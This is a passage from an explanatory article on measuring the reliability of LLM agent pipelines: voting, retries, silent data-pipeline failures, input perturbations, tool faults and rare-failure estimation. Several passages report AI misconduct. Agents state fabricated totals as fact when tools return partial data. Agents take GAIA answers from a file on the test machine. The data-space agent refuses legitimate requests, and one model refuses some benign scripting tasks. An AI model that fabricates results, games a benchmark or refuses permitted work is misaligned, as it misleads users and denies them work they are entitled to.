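Raising the lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes and, if errors are independent, raises the chance of solving a puzzle without a mistake from 34% to 99%. A task 100 times as long would need a lead of only about five. Meyerson and colleagues chose the smallest lead that their measurements suggested would give a 95% chance of success. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of three would give about a 99.9% chance.

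The method depends on small steps. If each reply covered 100 moves, with a 1% chance of error per move, only 37% of replies would be entirely correct, and the program would need many more replies before enough of them matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

### One puzzle or a million steps

If the steps are independent, 1,048,575 steps without an error put the upper bound on the failure rate per step at about three in a million, by the rule of three. But the experiment ran the whole puzzle only once, and one success in one run puts the upper bound on the failure rate per puzzle at 95%.

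These two bounds are the same result in different units. A pipeline that gets three moves in a million wrong would solve the puzzle without an error about 5% of the time. The clean record is therefore strong evidence that the next 1,000 moves will be correct, but almost no evidence about whether the next million will be.

Meyerson and colleagues have a good reply, because they recorded much more than the final result. The votes show how close the pipeline came to making mistakes. The number of undecided steps fell steeply with each round of voting after the third, as the theory predicted. The correct answer would also have won every step under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins. In tests, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. These results are better grounds for predicting another success than the one flawless puzzle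 is.

The results are most convincing for typical steps. A few steps where the model is wrong unusually often could still cause a failure on the next puzzle. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the same 10,000 random steps twice and found none that it got wrong both times. Even so, up to 0.03% of steps could be of this kind, or about 300 in the full puzzle.

If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps of the full run at most. There were many more such steps when long replies were counted and badly formatted ones were repaired. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of the repeated errors, but not all.

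One step, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. In two wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be the top disk instead of disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. The model wrote the new position differently in each reply, so the two counted as different answers and split the wrong votes. The correct answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew extra samples.

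Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If only 40% of votes are correct and the rest agree with each other, requiring a three-vote lead picks the correct answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead picks it less than 2% of the time. Such errors repeat on the same input, so Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

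The puzzle is also unusually well suited to this method. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a plan, not whether it could devise one. Each step has one correct answer, so a program can count matching votes. The researchers could also calculate every answer in advance, which made it easy to measure error rates and choose a model. Few of these advantages apply to a refund dispute, where two good replies to a customer will rarely use the same words.

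The researchers also tried a more general version, in which agents divide the task up themselves and vote on the pieces. As the researchers raised the number of votes required, this version came to solve all the five-digit multiplication problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is promising, but the tasks are far smaller than the million-move puzzle.

### Error rates calculated from a voting formula

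A voting formula can also produce an impressive error rate that nobody has observed. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report 3.4 errors per million actions from a system developed at their company, Lyzr. It takes a vote among five model replies, and up to 13 when the vote is close, although each reply alone is wrong 5% of the time. An appendix explains that the error figures follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. (For 13 voters that formula actually gives about one error per million. The figure of 3.4 is the target in the Six Sigma manufacturing standard.)

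The same paper contains a formula for correlated errors and estimates a correlation of 0.08 between models from different companies. Together these give an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million actions. The true rate could be much lower, but the paper's theory doesn't guarantee anything close to 3.4 per million. To support that figure by counting, Patel and colleagues would need about 880,000 actions without an error. They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

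### When retries count as reliability

The success rate after retries is the right one to report if the deployed pipeline will make the same retries under the same limits and failed attempts do no harm. For example, a customer who receives the right refund has no reason to care that the first database query failed.

The success rate that matters can depend on how long users will wait. In Verma's test, none of Haiku's steps passed on the first attempt, 51% passed within two attempts and 95% within four. If users will only wait for two attempts, the relevant figure is 51%. A company can account for this by counting a run as a success only if it finishes within a stated time.

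Retries also cost money. Haiku used 9.4 attempts per finished run, counting those in unfinished runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 used 3.2, close to the minimum of three. A model with a low price per call could therefore cost more per finished run. Voting also adds cost, since a lead of three means paying for at least three replies at every step.

Retries are most dangerous when an attempt changes something permanently. Suppose the refund tool sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The pipeline records a failed attempt, tries again and pays the customer twice. For actions like this, the company should count errors per attempt as well as per run. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing permanent harm, a run with nine attempts has about a 0.9% chance of causing it. Allowing more retries would then raise both the share of runs that finish and the share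 that cause harm.

The company can avoid most of this by using retries and votes before the payment. Several model calls can vote on whether the customer is owed a refund and how much, because a discarded vote moves no money. The pipeline then sends the payment once and, if no confirmation arrives, checks the payments table before trying again.

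## Data pipelines that passed their test and failed when data arrived late or twice

Some programs handle a record correctly the first time but go wrong when the same record comes back, as when a retry pays a customer twice. Kothari (2026), in *ArrivalBench*, tested for this problem in data pipelines that agents had written. A data pipeline is a program that takes in new records, such as sales, and keeps a table, such as revenue per day, up to date. Unlike an agent pipeline, it contains no model once written. Four of the eleven models wrote data pipelines that passed a fixed test every time. When Kothari delivered the same data late or twice, between 7% and 48% of those pipelines produced wrong tables without raising an error.

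### The same records, delivered differently

Kothari prepared 40 tasks, and each model attempted every task five times. Each task asks for a SQL script that runs once for each batch of arriving records, on a database that keeps its contents between runs. Kothari explained this in the prompt and added that the script would receive only the current batch and must store any history it needed. The prompt didn't mention that records might arrive late or more than once.

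For the fixed test, the harness loaded all the records as a single batch, ran the script once and compared the resulting table with the correct one. If they differed, the agent saw the differences and could try again, for up to three turns in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scripts passed 67.5% of the time on the first turn and 100% by the third. Kothari also examined nine existing benchmarks for data work. Seven ask for code that could sensibly run more than once, and all seven grade it on a single run.

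The harness then ran each finished script on the same records, but with some arriving late, out of order or twice, or with the script crashing partway through a batch and restarting. Each script was tested under four or five such changes and counted as a failure if it produced even one wrong table.

A finished script always turns the same batches into the same table, so repeating the fixed test would have revealed nothing new.

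### A sale counted twice

However the records arrive, the final table must equal one that separate code calculates from the complete log:

$$\text{table after any delivery} = \text{table recomputed from the full log}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the delivery, so any difference comes from how the script handled it. Kothari counts crashes separately from wrong tables, because a team notices a crash at once but may not find a wrong revenue figure for months.

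In one example, the script correctly reported revenue of 425 from three sales that arrived in one batch. Before storing a sale, it checked whether the sale's ID was already in its history, so it skipped a copy that arrived in a later batch. But when two copies of a sale for 250 arrived in the same batch, neither was in the history yet, so the script stored both. It reported revenue of 675, which is 59% too high, and raised no error.

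| Model | Passed the fixed test | Failed silently when delivery changed | Silent failures when Kothari repeated the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48.2% | 44.4% |

The silent failure rate is the share of scripts that failed silently among those that passed the fixed test, excluding any that crashed. The 100% figures exclude requests that produced no script, such as the 10 out of 200 that Claude Opus 5 refused. Across all eleven models, the pass rate on the fixed test ranged only from 86% to 100%, while the silent failure rate ranged from 7.0% to 79.2%.

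By the rule of three, passing all 40 tasks puts an upper bound of about 7.5% on the failure rate. Claude Sonnet 5 failed silently at more than six times that rate. The two figures don't conflict, because the bound applies only to the condition tested, a single clean batch.

Repeated records caused more failures than late or out-of-order ones for all eleven models. Claude Sonnet 5's scripts produced the right table at least 98.9% of the time when records came late or out of order, but only 51.8% of the time under the worst kind of repetition.

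### A warning that turned wrong totals into crashes

Kothari added a paragraph to the prompt and repeated the experiment with four models. The paragraph listed ways the records might arrive and required the final table to be correct under all of them.

| Model | Silent failures | Crashed or produced no script | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% → 35.1% | 30.5% → 29.5% | 67.5% → 54.5% |
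| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% → 10.5% | 9.0% → 37.0% | 51.0% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% → 0% | 5.0% → 1.5% | 21.0% → 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7.0% → 0% |

(The columns don't add up because the silent-failure rate leaves out scripts that crashed.)

The warning cut Claude Sonnet 5's silent failures by 37.7 percentage points, but it cut failures of all kinds by only 7. It led the model to write scripts that told the database to reject repeated IDs, and the database then stopped the script when a duplicate arrived. This is an improvement because a team can repair a stopped script before anyone relies on its total, but the company still doesn't have its revenue table. Judging the warning therefore takes both figures, since the drop in silent failures alone would overstate its benefit and the drop in total failures alone would understate it.

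Kothari also tried a prompt that described a design instead of the dangers. It told agents to store a record only if its ID was not already present, then calculate the table from the stored records. Claude Haiku 4.5's silent failures fell from 52.2% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5's did not fall, and the double-counted sale comes from this group. Kothari had thought the instruction was complete, but it didn't cover two copies arriving in the same batch, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it literally. Of its 200 scripts, 67 guarded against such copies anyway. None of those failed silently on duplicates, but 40.3% crashed. The other 133 never crashed on duplicates, but 72.2% gave a wrong table.

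The warning paragraph nearly lists the tests. The zeros for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that strong models can handle delivery problems named in the prompt, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody thought to include.

### Forty tasks or 200 scripts

With the warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's 200 scripts passed all 1,575 checks. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.2% if each check counts as an observation, 1.5% if each script does, and 7.5% if each task does, which is the bound Kothari reports.

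The results without the warning support that choice. GPT-5.6 Sol's 14 silent failures all came from five of the 40 tasks, and all five produced failures again when Kothari repeated the experiment. Because scripts for the same task form a cluster, the 1.5% bound holds only for the average over these 40 tasks. For other tasks of the same kind, 7.5% is the better figure, although Kothari didn't draw the tasks at random, so it is unclear exactly which wider set they represent.

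### How far the rates carry over

Kothari built the tasks to expose this kind of mistake and checked that each change in delivery disturbed the task it applied to. The rates show how often scripts break when records arrive late or twice. They are not failure rates in use, because they don't show how often records arrive that way.

To estimate how often a pipeline will fail in use, a company would need to know how often data arrives late or twice. According to the documentation of Kafka, a widely used system for passing records between programs, messages may arrive more than once. If a revenue pipeline that can't handle duplicates receives a duplicate sale on one day in 100, it has about a 60% chance of recording a wrong total at least once in 90 days. If duplicates came on one day in 10,000, the chance would be under 1%.

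Some scripts failed even when no records arrived late or twice. Only 60.8% of the scripts by Mistral's Codestral that had passed the fixed test still gave the right table when the records came in several batches in the right order. Counting only scripts that could handle in-order batches lowers the silent-failure rates of eight models, in one case by 16.1 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 don't change.

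Kothari counts dropping late records as a failure, which is debatable. Some data systems deliberately drop records that arrive after a cut-off, and a team might accept that to store less history. This rule can't explain much of the contrast for the four models that passed the fixed test every time, because at least 96% of their scripts handled late records correctly.

Four professional data engineers also wrote 19 scripts for five of the tasks, without the chance to correct them against the fixed test. Thirteen passed it. Excluding crashes, the engineers' scripts handled duplicates more often (six of nine cases) than late records (three of seven). These numbers are far too small to compare people with models, but they suggest that the models' weakness with duplicates isn't due only to harder duplicate tests. Seven of the engineers' scripts passed the fixed test and never crashed, but four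 of those failed silently, so the fixed test wasn't a dependable check on human work either.

Kothari found three defects in the harness. The first discarded scripts that began with a comment, including four by MiniMax M3, and restoring them raised that model's silent-failure rate from 48.2% to 50.2%. The second was a limit on output length that cut off 14 other attempts. Rerunning those with a higher limit changed two models' rates by at most 1.3 points. The third could stop the grading but not change a mark, and Kothari noticed it only when repeating the experiment. None of these defects comes close to explaining the gap between the two tests. A bigger limitation is that one person wrote all 40 tasks for one database system, and nobody else has reviewed them.

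Checking a finished script under all the deliveries takes about 1.2 seconds and no model calls, so a company that already uses an agent to write data pipelines could add the check at almost no cost.

### Reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues changed the conditions while the agents were working. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version of the study, reports 14 models and 500 runs of whole benchmarks. The final version covers 15 models. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench, with five attempts per task.

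The researchers then gave the agents reworded requests, tools with renamed fields and different date formats, and tools that sometimes failed. GPT-4o reworded the requests and imitated hurried users. For example, it turned a formal question about the population of the capital where the Eiffel Tower stands into a lower-case fragment ending in "latest census pls". Each robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1.

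On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the newest scores, 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for handling tool failures. Scores for handling rewording run from 0.76 to 0.96. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows a wider range for rewording, from 0.66 to 1.00. The most accurate agent there normally succeeds on 79.2% of tasks. Tool failures don't lower that rate, but its rewording score of 0.88 means that rewording lowers it to about 70%.

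Results also varied when agents repeated the same task under the same conditions. The essay reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, and the tracker now shows it between 0.55 and 0.87. The increase does not necessarily mean that agents have become more consistent, because the researchers have since corrected the formula, which used to give zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. GPT-5.5's overall consistency score, which also covers the steps taken and resources used, is 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on customer service, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

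The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA tasks from a file on the test machine or from copies online. They blocked access to both before producing the new scores, so differences from the first version may be partly due to a fairer test.

Other studies found similar drops. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, and the success rate of one fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests were reworded and included irrelevant details.

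*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models and went beyond rewording. It altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors. Each altered task still had a solution, though the agent sometimes had to ask the user for a missing fact. Every model did worse, and the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on office work and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks that use many software tools.

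Normal scores were a poor guide to how far a model's score would fall. On the office tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best normal score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. The test used 25 tasks from each benchmark, so small differences between models mean little, but a 41-point drop is hard to attribute to the small sample.

### Tool results that look right

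The high scores for tool failures in Rabanser and colleagues' study mainly show that agents can cope with an occasional clear error message. The researchers set faults to occur in 20% of tool calls. But in the code printed in the paper, the harness retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults would reach the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls. Nine in ten faults were obvious ones, such as timeouts and server errors, and only one in 20 was incomplete data.

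Agents do much worse with damaged data that looks normal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models in 2,100 runs with faults in files, databases and web services. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied access, agents gave such an answer in 15.3% of runs and usually reported that they couldn't get the data. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave one in 38.3% of runs. In one of those runs, an agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true total was 48,750.

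*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed faulty tool results. Six models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of that 58.8% may be false alarms. An instruction to check every tool result made no difference in the two models that received it.

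Retries don't help with these faults either, because no error triggers a retry. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with the same fault, with and without a fix. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised success after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When data was out of date, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten with every fix tested. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios.

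Testers who add faults also need a fault-free baseline. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout or a wrong value, the rate was about 60%, so most of the apparent effect of these faults was ordinary variation between runs. Only removing a tool made a clear difference, lowering the rate to 39.9%.

A clean record is useful as a baseline for later tests. Suppose the refund pipeline succeeded in 300 ordinary runs, and the company then does 50 runs in which the order database returns out-of-date records. If three of those fail, the company can be fairly sure that the out-of-date records caused the failures. If the records made no difference, there would be only about a 0.3% chance that all three failures would fall among those 50 runs.

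## Failures concentrated in a few inputs

Kothari's scripts went wrong when records arrived late or twice, but a program can also fail on an ordinary request because of one detail in it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such details in school mathematics problems. The researchers turned nine word problems into templates and made about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names, objects and numbers. In three combinations of model and template, a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures.

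### A fraction that caused most of the errors

The models were small, and each test was a single question with no tools or later steps. For each variant, Kim and colleagues took a vote among several answers from the same model and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure.

| Model | Problem | Value behind most failures | Share of variants with that value | Share of failures | Overall failure rate |
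|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water in a drink | 1 cup in the ratio | 6.7% | 86% | 0.020% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coloured juggling balls | 2/7 of the balls | 3.2% | 82% | 0.034% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | A field of 35 units | 11% | 81% | 0.095% |

(The last column is for the largest number of votes tested, 16 or 24. Some other templates were much harder, with failure rates of up to 7.2%.)

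Each model tended to repeat a specific error. In a problem where 2/7 of 84 golf balls were blue, gpt-oss repeatedly gave the number of blue balls as 12 instead of 24. Qwen's problem involved adding teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, and the model often converted between the two units using 16 teaspoons per cup instead of 48.

The published figures together suggest that gpt-oss failed on only about 1% to 4% of the variants containing 2/7, depending on the number of votes, so the other numbers in the question matter too. A tester who tried 2/7 in one or two questions could easily conclude that it was harmless.

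An agent makes many model calls in a run, and any of them could contain an error of this kind. Agents also show the strong differences between tasks that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports that repeated attempts at the same coding issue mostly ended the same way, with a correlation of at least 0.71 in all four settings. Two different agent programs using the same model family tended to struggle with the same issues. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), differences between tasks explained 78% of the variance in one agent's scores, and the median task's score hardly varied between repeats. These studies make it likely that an agent's failures will cluster in particular requests, though they don't show that a single value in the request is responsible.

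### 300 runs that miss the fault

Suppose 5% of the refund company's customers paid by gift card, and the pipeline fails on half of their requests but never on anyone else's. Its failure rate in use is then 2.5%.

If the test happens to contain no gift-card requests, all 300 runs will succeed. The company will then quote an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate, less than half the true rate of 2.5%. A longer test without gift-card requests makes the error worse, because the quoted bound falls to 0.03% after 10,000 clean runs while the true rate stays the same. Repeating the tested requests might reveal occasional failures on them, but it can't show how the agent handles gift cards.

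If the company had instead drawn 300 requests at random from those its customers send, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about one in 2,000. Random selection works here because the fault affects a fair number of customers. Random selection is much less likely to reveal the fraction problem, since gpt-oss would have about a 90% chance of passing 300 random variants of the juggling question. The upper bound would still be valid, but the tester wouldn't learn that the fault exists.

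### Why voting leaves the repeated errors

Kim and colleagues print sets of answers that show why voting corrects some errors and not others. In one problem, the right answer was 25%. Qwen gave that answer three times out of eight, and its five wrong answers were 24.75, 24.73, 24.72 and, twice, 24.7. The correct answer would win the vote because no wrong answer appeared more than twice.

In another problem, the correct answer was 4,230, and Qwen had to multiply 15 by 47 to reach it. Of seven printed answers, four were 3,930, two were 4,170 and one was correct. More votes would make 3,930 more likely to win. As in the million-step puzzle, voting favours the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right.

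The effect on the failure rate therefore depends on which kind of error is more common. Raising the number of votes from 4 to 16 cut Qwen's failure rate from 0.295% to 0.020% on the sugar problem, but only from 0.44% to 0.31% on the harvest problem. The remaining failures were also more concentrated in a few values, so a pipeline that uses voting may rarely fail overall but fail nearly every time it receives a particular request.

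Voting can do more harm on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote among 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, because voting helped a great deal on some of the other questions. Agreement among the votes wasn't a dependable sign of a correct answer. On the questions where the votes agreed most, one model was right 52.5% of the time and the other only 28.6%.

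Using a larger model may not remove failures that recur on the same inputs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes each question 16 times and separated the errors that came up every time from those that varied. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters and is now old, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

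Using a second model looks more promising. One of the models made the same error every time on some questions, and a larger model from another company consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. Having different models vote, or having one check another's answers, could therefore catch many errors that repeated answers from one model would confirm.

### Searching for failures and still estimating a rate

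Ordinary random testing is an expensive way to measure rare failures. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million samples. Since failures are concentrated, they use the cross-entropy method, which learns where failures occur and samples more often there. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of variants, at first giving every value of each parameter an equal chance, and test the model on them.
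2. Keep the variants that failed.
3. For each parameter, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, correcting for how often the search sampled it. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. Repeat this for ten rounds.
5. Mix in between 10% and 50% of the original sampling, so that every variant can still come up.
6. Test the model on a final sample and weight the failures back to the original mix.

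The weighting in the last step is called importance sampling. Let $p_v$ be the probability of drawing variant $v$ in the original mix and $q_v$ its probability after the search. Each failed variant gets the weight $w_v = p_v/q_v$, and the estimate from $n$ tested variants is

$$\text{failure rate} \approx \frac{\text{sum of } w_v \text{ over the failed variants}}{n}$$

If the search makes a variant ten times as likely to appear, each failure on that variant counts one tenth as much. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is right on average as long as every variant that can fail has some chance of appearing.

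Suppose the refund company uses this method and the search raises gift-card requests from 5% of the test to 50%. In 300 runs, about 150 involve gift cards and 75 of those fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, so the estimate is 75 × 0.1 / 300, which equals the true failure rate of 2.5%. Its standard error is 0.25 percentage points. Random testing would need about 3,900 runs to be as precise.

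In the best result Kim and colleagues found across many combinations of settings, the method needed 156 times fewer inferences (questions put to the model) than uniform sampling. This was for Gemini on the harvest problem. For the same problem, the reduction was about 83 to 85 times with a larger share of the original sampling mixed in, and there was hardly any reduction with 4 votes instead of 16. The median reduction across all the paper's reported combinations with 10% of the original sampling was a little under threefold. The method reduces the number of inferences most when failures are rare and concentrated, and very little when they are spread out.

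It can also separate models that would look identical in a short test. On a problem about fish, gpt-oss failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%. Their chances of passing 300 random variants without a failure are about 93% and 83%, so a perfect record would be almost no evidence of which is better.

To use the method on an agent pipeline, a company would have to describe requests by parameters such as payment method, currency and order age, and know how common each combination is. It would also need a dependable grader and many runs, since the smallest search in the paper draws 5,000 samples, not counting any extra ones for the final estimate. That seems feasible for refunds on a test database, but not for a pipeline where each run takes hours.

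### When the search finds nothing

If a round produces no failures, the sampling probabilities stay the same. After ten such rounds, the company has run a long random test without a failure, so the ordinary upper bound on the failure rate applies. This happened in Kim and colleagues' study for nine combinations of model and template, where about 100,000 variants with eight votes each produced no failures.

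The reported upper limit on the failure rate for these combinations is 0.00053%, which a million clean runs would support at 99% confidence. But the million results were drawn repeatedly from stored answers, so the limit is probably too low. With 100,000 fresh runs, it would be 0.0053%.

A subtler problem arises when the search finds only some of the faults. Suppose it finds the gift-card failures and moves most of its sampling there, but a second, much rarer fault affects orders from one country. Requests from that country may then appear only a tenth as often as they originally did. Most final samples will contain no failures of the second kind, so the estimate will usually be a little too low, though it is still right on average over many repetitions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case with a related method, in which the search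 often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs and the estimated probability fell to zero.

Searching through inputs doesn't help if the same input fails only once in thousands of tries. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a model that has to write code to compare two secret tokens safely. In 2,000 tries each before and after safety training, the model typically produced no unsafe code, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped.

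The method reverses and exaggerates the changes that the training made to the model's token probabilities until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there and uses it to estimate the rate in the original model. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 graded outputs, but it needs full token probabilities from the model before and after the training. A company that rents access to a model usually can't get these.

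### Random, targeted and convenient test cases

Software engineers have long debated whether to test on typical inputs or on those most likely to fail. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call these approaches operational testing and debug testing. Operational testing samples inputs at random, according to the frequencies expected in use, so it can estimate a failure rate. Debug testing looks for faults where the tester suspects them. It may find more faults, but their number doesn't show how often users will encounter a failure.

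In their analysis, neither targeted nor random testing always leaves the program more reliable after the developer has fixed the faults it found. A targeted search could find 20 faults that each affect one request in a million and miss one that affects one in 1,000. Fixing the 20 would remove 20 failures per million requests, while the missed fault would still cause 1,000. But if the tester guesses well where the faults are, a targeted search can find an important one long before random requests trigger it.

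*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) shows how efficiently a targeted search can find agent failures. The study replayed 824 recorded runs of an airline agent on 70 scenarios. A program chose each next scenario by weighing how likely the agent seemed to fail, how little information the program had about the scenario and how much damage a failure would do. With 50 runs, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a search with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% when the runs were spread evenly. Part of the gain came from avoiding the 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed in the recordings.

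Because the highest severity score was 5, at least 43 of those 50 runs must have failed on average. That figure depends on which scenarios the program chose to run, so it can't be used as the agent's failure rate. The score also counts every repeated failure of the same scenario, so 43 failures could come from a few faults. Kim and colleagues can estimate a failure rate from their search because they know how much more often it drew each input than the original mix would have.

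A convenience set consists of whatever cases were easiest to obtain, such as an existing dataset or the examples in a product demonstration. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of LLM benchmarks, found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling. A convenience set gives no sound basis for estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows how its cases relate to those the agent meets in use. It is also a poor way to find faults, because nobody chose the cases to expose them.

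### Cases that the developer has already made to work

Many test sets begin as the examples a developer used while building the pipeline. Anthropic recommends starting this way, with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures and what the team already checks by hand. It also recommends continually running a regression suite, which is a set of tasks the agent can already do. The pass rate should be close to 100%, and tasks from harder tests can move into the suite once the agent passes them reliably.

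A perfect record on a regression suite is normal because the developer kept working on the pipeline until those cases passed. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about how the pipeline will handle new requests. The record is still useful because a new failure would show that a change had broken something.

Suppose an early version of the refund pipeline fails on 10% of requests. The developer tries 30 requests, sees three fail, and adds an instruction to the prompt for each failure. All 30 requests now pass, but this doesn't show whether the failure rate on new requests has dropped by much. The rate may be much lower if the instructions correct general misunderstandings, but it is still close to 10% if each instruction helps only with the request that prompted it.

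Testing the pipeline on 30 new requests, drawn at random, would help show whether it still fails often. A pipeline that fails on 10% of requests has only about a 4% chance of passing all 30. If some fail and the developer fixes the failures, those 30 requests become development cases too, and the next reliability claim needs another fresh sample.

The same applies to faults found by a search. Kim and colleagues suggest using the values that cause failures as training data, or adding safeguards for them. That could remove most of the errors with 2/7 with little effort. The search should then start again from the original mix, because its learned probabilities would concentrate the testing on inputs whose faults the developer has just fixed.

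Readers of a test report usually can't tell which cases the developer had already worked on. The developer could record the date each case entered the test set, and give a separate success rate for cases nobody had tried before the final version was ready.

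## No violations where fixed code enforces the rule

Ordinary code can apply a rule to every request a pipeline receives, while testing covers only some of them. In the refund pipeline, for example, every payment could go through a function that rejects any amount above the order price. The model could still misread the request, but it couldn't overpay through that function. When a pipeline like this has a perfect record, the function may be stronger evidence against future overpayments than the number of clean runs.

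### 600 runs of a data-sharing agent

In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) built an agent pipeline for data spaces, networks where organisations share datasets while controlling who may use them. A provider can restrict a dataset to one region, one type of organisation or one purpose, or charge for it. Getting the data usually takes custom code for each provider's terms. With this pipeline, a user types a request in plain language, and a small open model (Magistral Small) searches the catalogues, negotiates a contract and downloads the data. Other agents can train a machine-learning model on the data and plot the results, and a verification agent checks the contract and the finished work.

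The test had three providers and five kinds of request. Three kinds each matched a single provider, one matched more than one and required the cheapest, and one matched none, so the pipeline had to refuse it. Combining the five kinds of request with four amounts of follow-up work and three styles of wording gave 60 configurations, each run ten times.

88.7% of runs succeeded (95% interval 85.9% to 91.0%), and no run gave users data that a provider's policy prohibited. In 23 of the 60 configurations, some of the ten runs succeeded and others failed. The success rate was 98% for technical wording, 96% for expert wording and 72% for casual wording such as "Get me those digit pics", so about 56 of the 68 failures came from casual requests. Real users who write casually might succeed more often, because the harness answered the agent's questions from a fixed script and the agent often gave up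 when the scripted answer was too vague.

Almost all the wrong decisions were refusals of requests that the pipeline should have fulfilled. A pipeline that refused everything would also have had no violations, and it would have had a 20% task success rate, because refusal was correct for one in five kinds of request. A report of zero violations therefore means little without the success rate.

### The 120 runs that could show a leak

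Zero violations in 600 runs gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the violation rate. But in 480 of those runs, the user had a right to a suitable dataset. The pipeline had to refuse a request in only the other 120, which give an upper bound of about 2.5% on the share of such requests that would wrongly get data.

Both calculations are correct, but they bound different rates. If a share $s$ of requests is forbidden and the pipeline wrongly grants a share $g$ of those, violations make up $s \times g$ of all requests. In the test $s$ was 20%, so if $g$ is 2.5%, violations make up 0.5% of all runs. A provider worried about ineligible users needs to know $g$, since those users may send only forbidden requests.

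Even 2.5% may be too optimistic, because all 120 runs used the same kind of request. They cover 12 configurations, and if each configuration either always leaks or never does, the bound is 22%. But the 480 ordinary runs are some evidence too. Grunewald and colleagues included datasets in the catalogues as traps, with the right content but conditions that the user didn't meet, so the agent could have tried to break a policy on an ordinary request. The study didn't measure how likely the agent was to choose a trap, so it is unclear how much the ordinary runs add to the 120.

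### A signature that the model can't forge

How the providers' software decides is better evidence than the count. A service that all participants trust gives each user digital credentials, which state facts such as the user's location and type of organisation, and signs each one with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the credential. Before agreeing to a contract, the provider's own software checks the signature and compares the signed facts with its policy.

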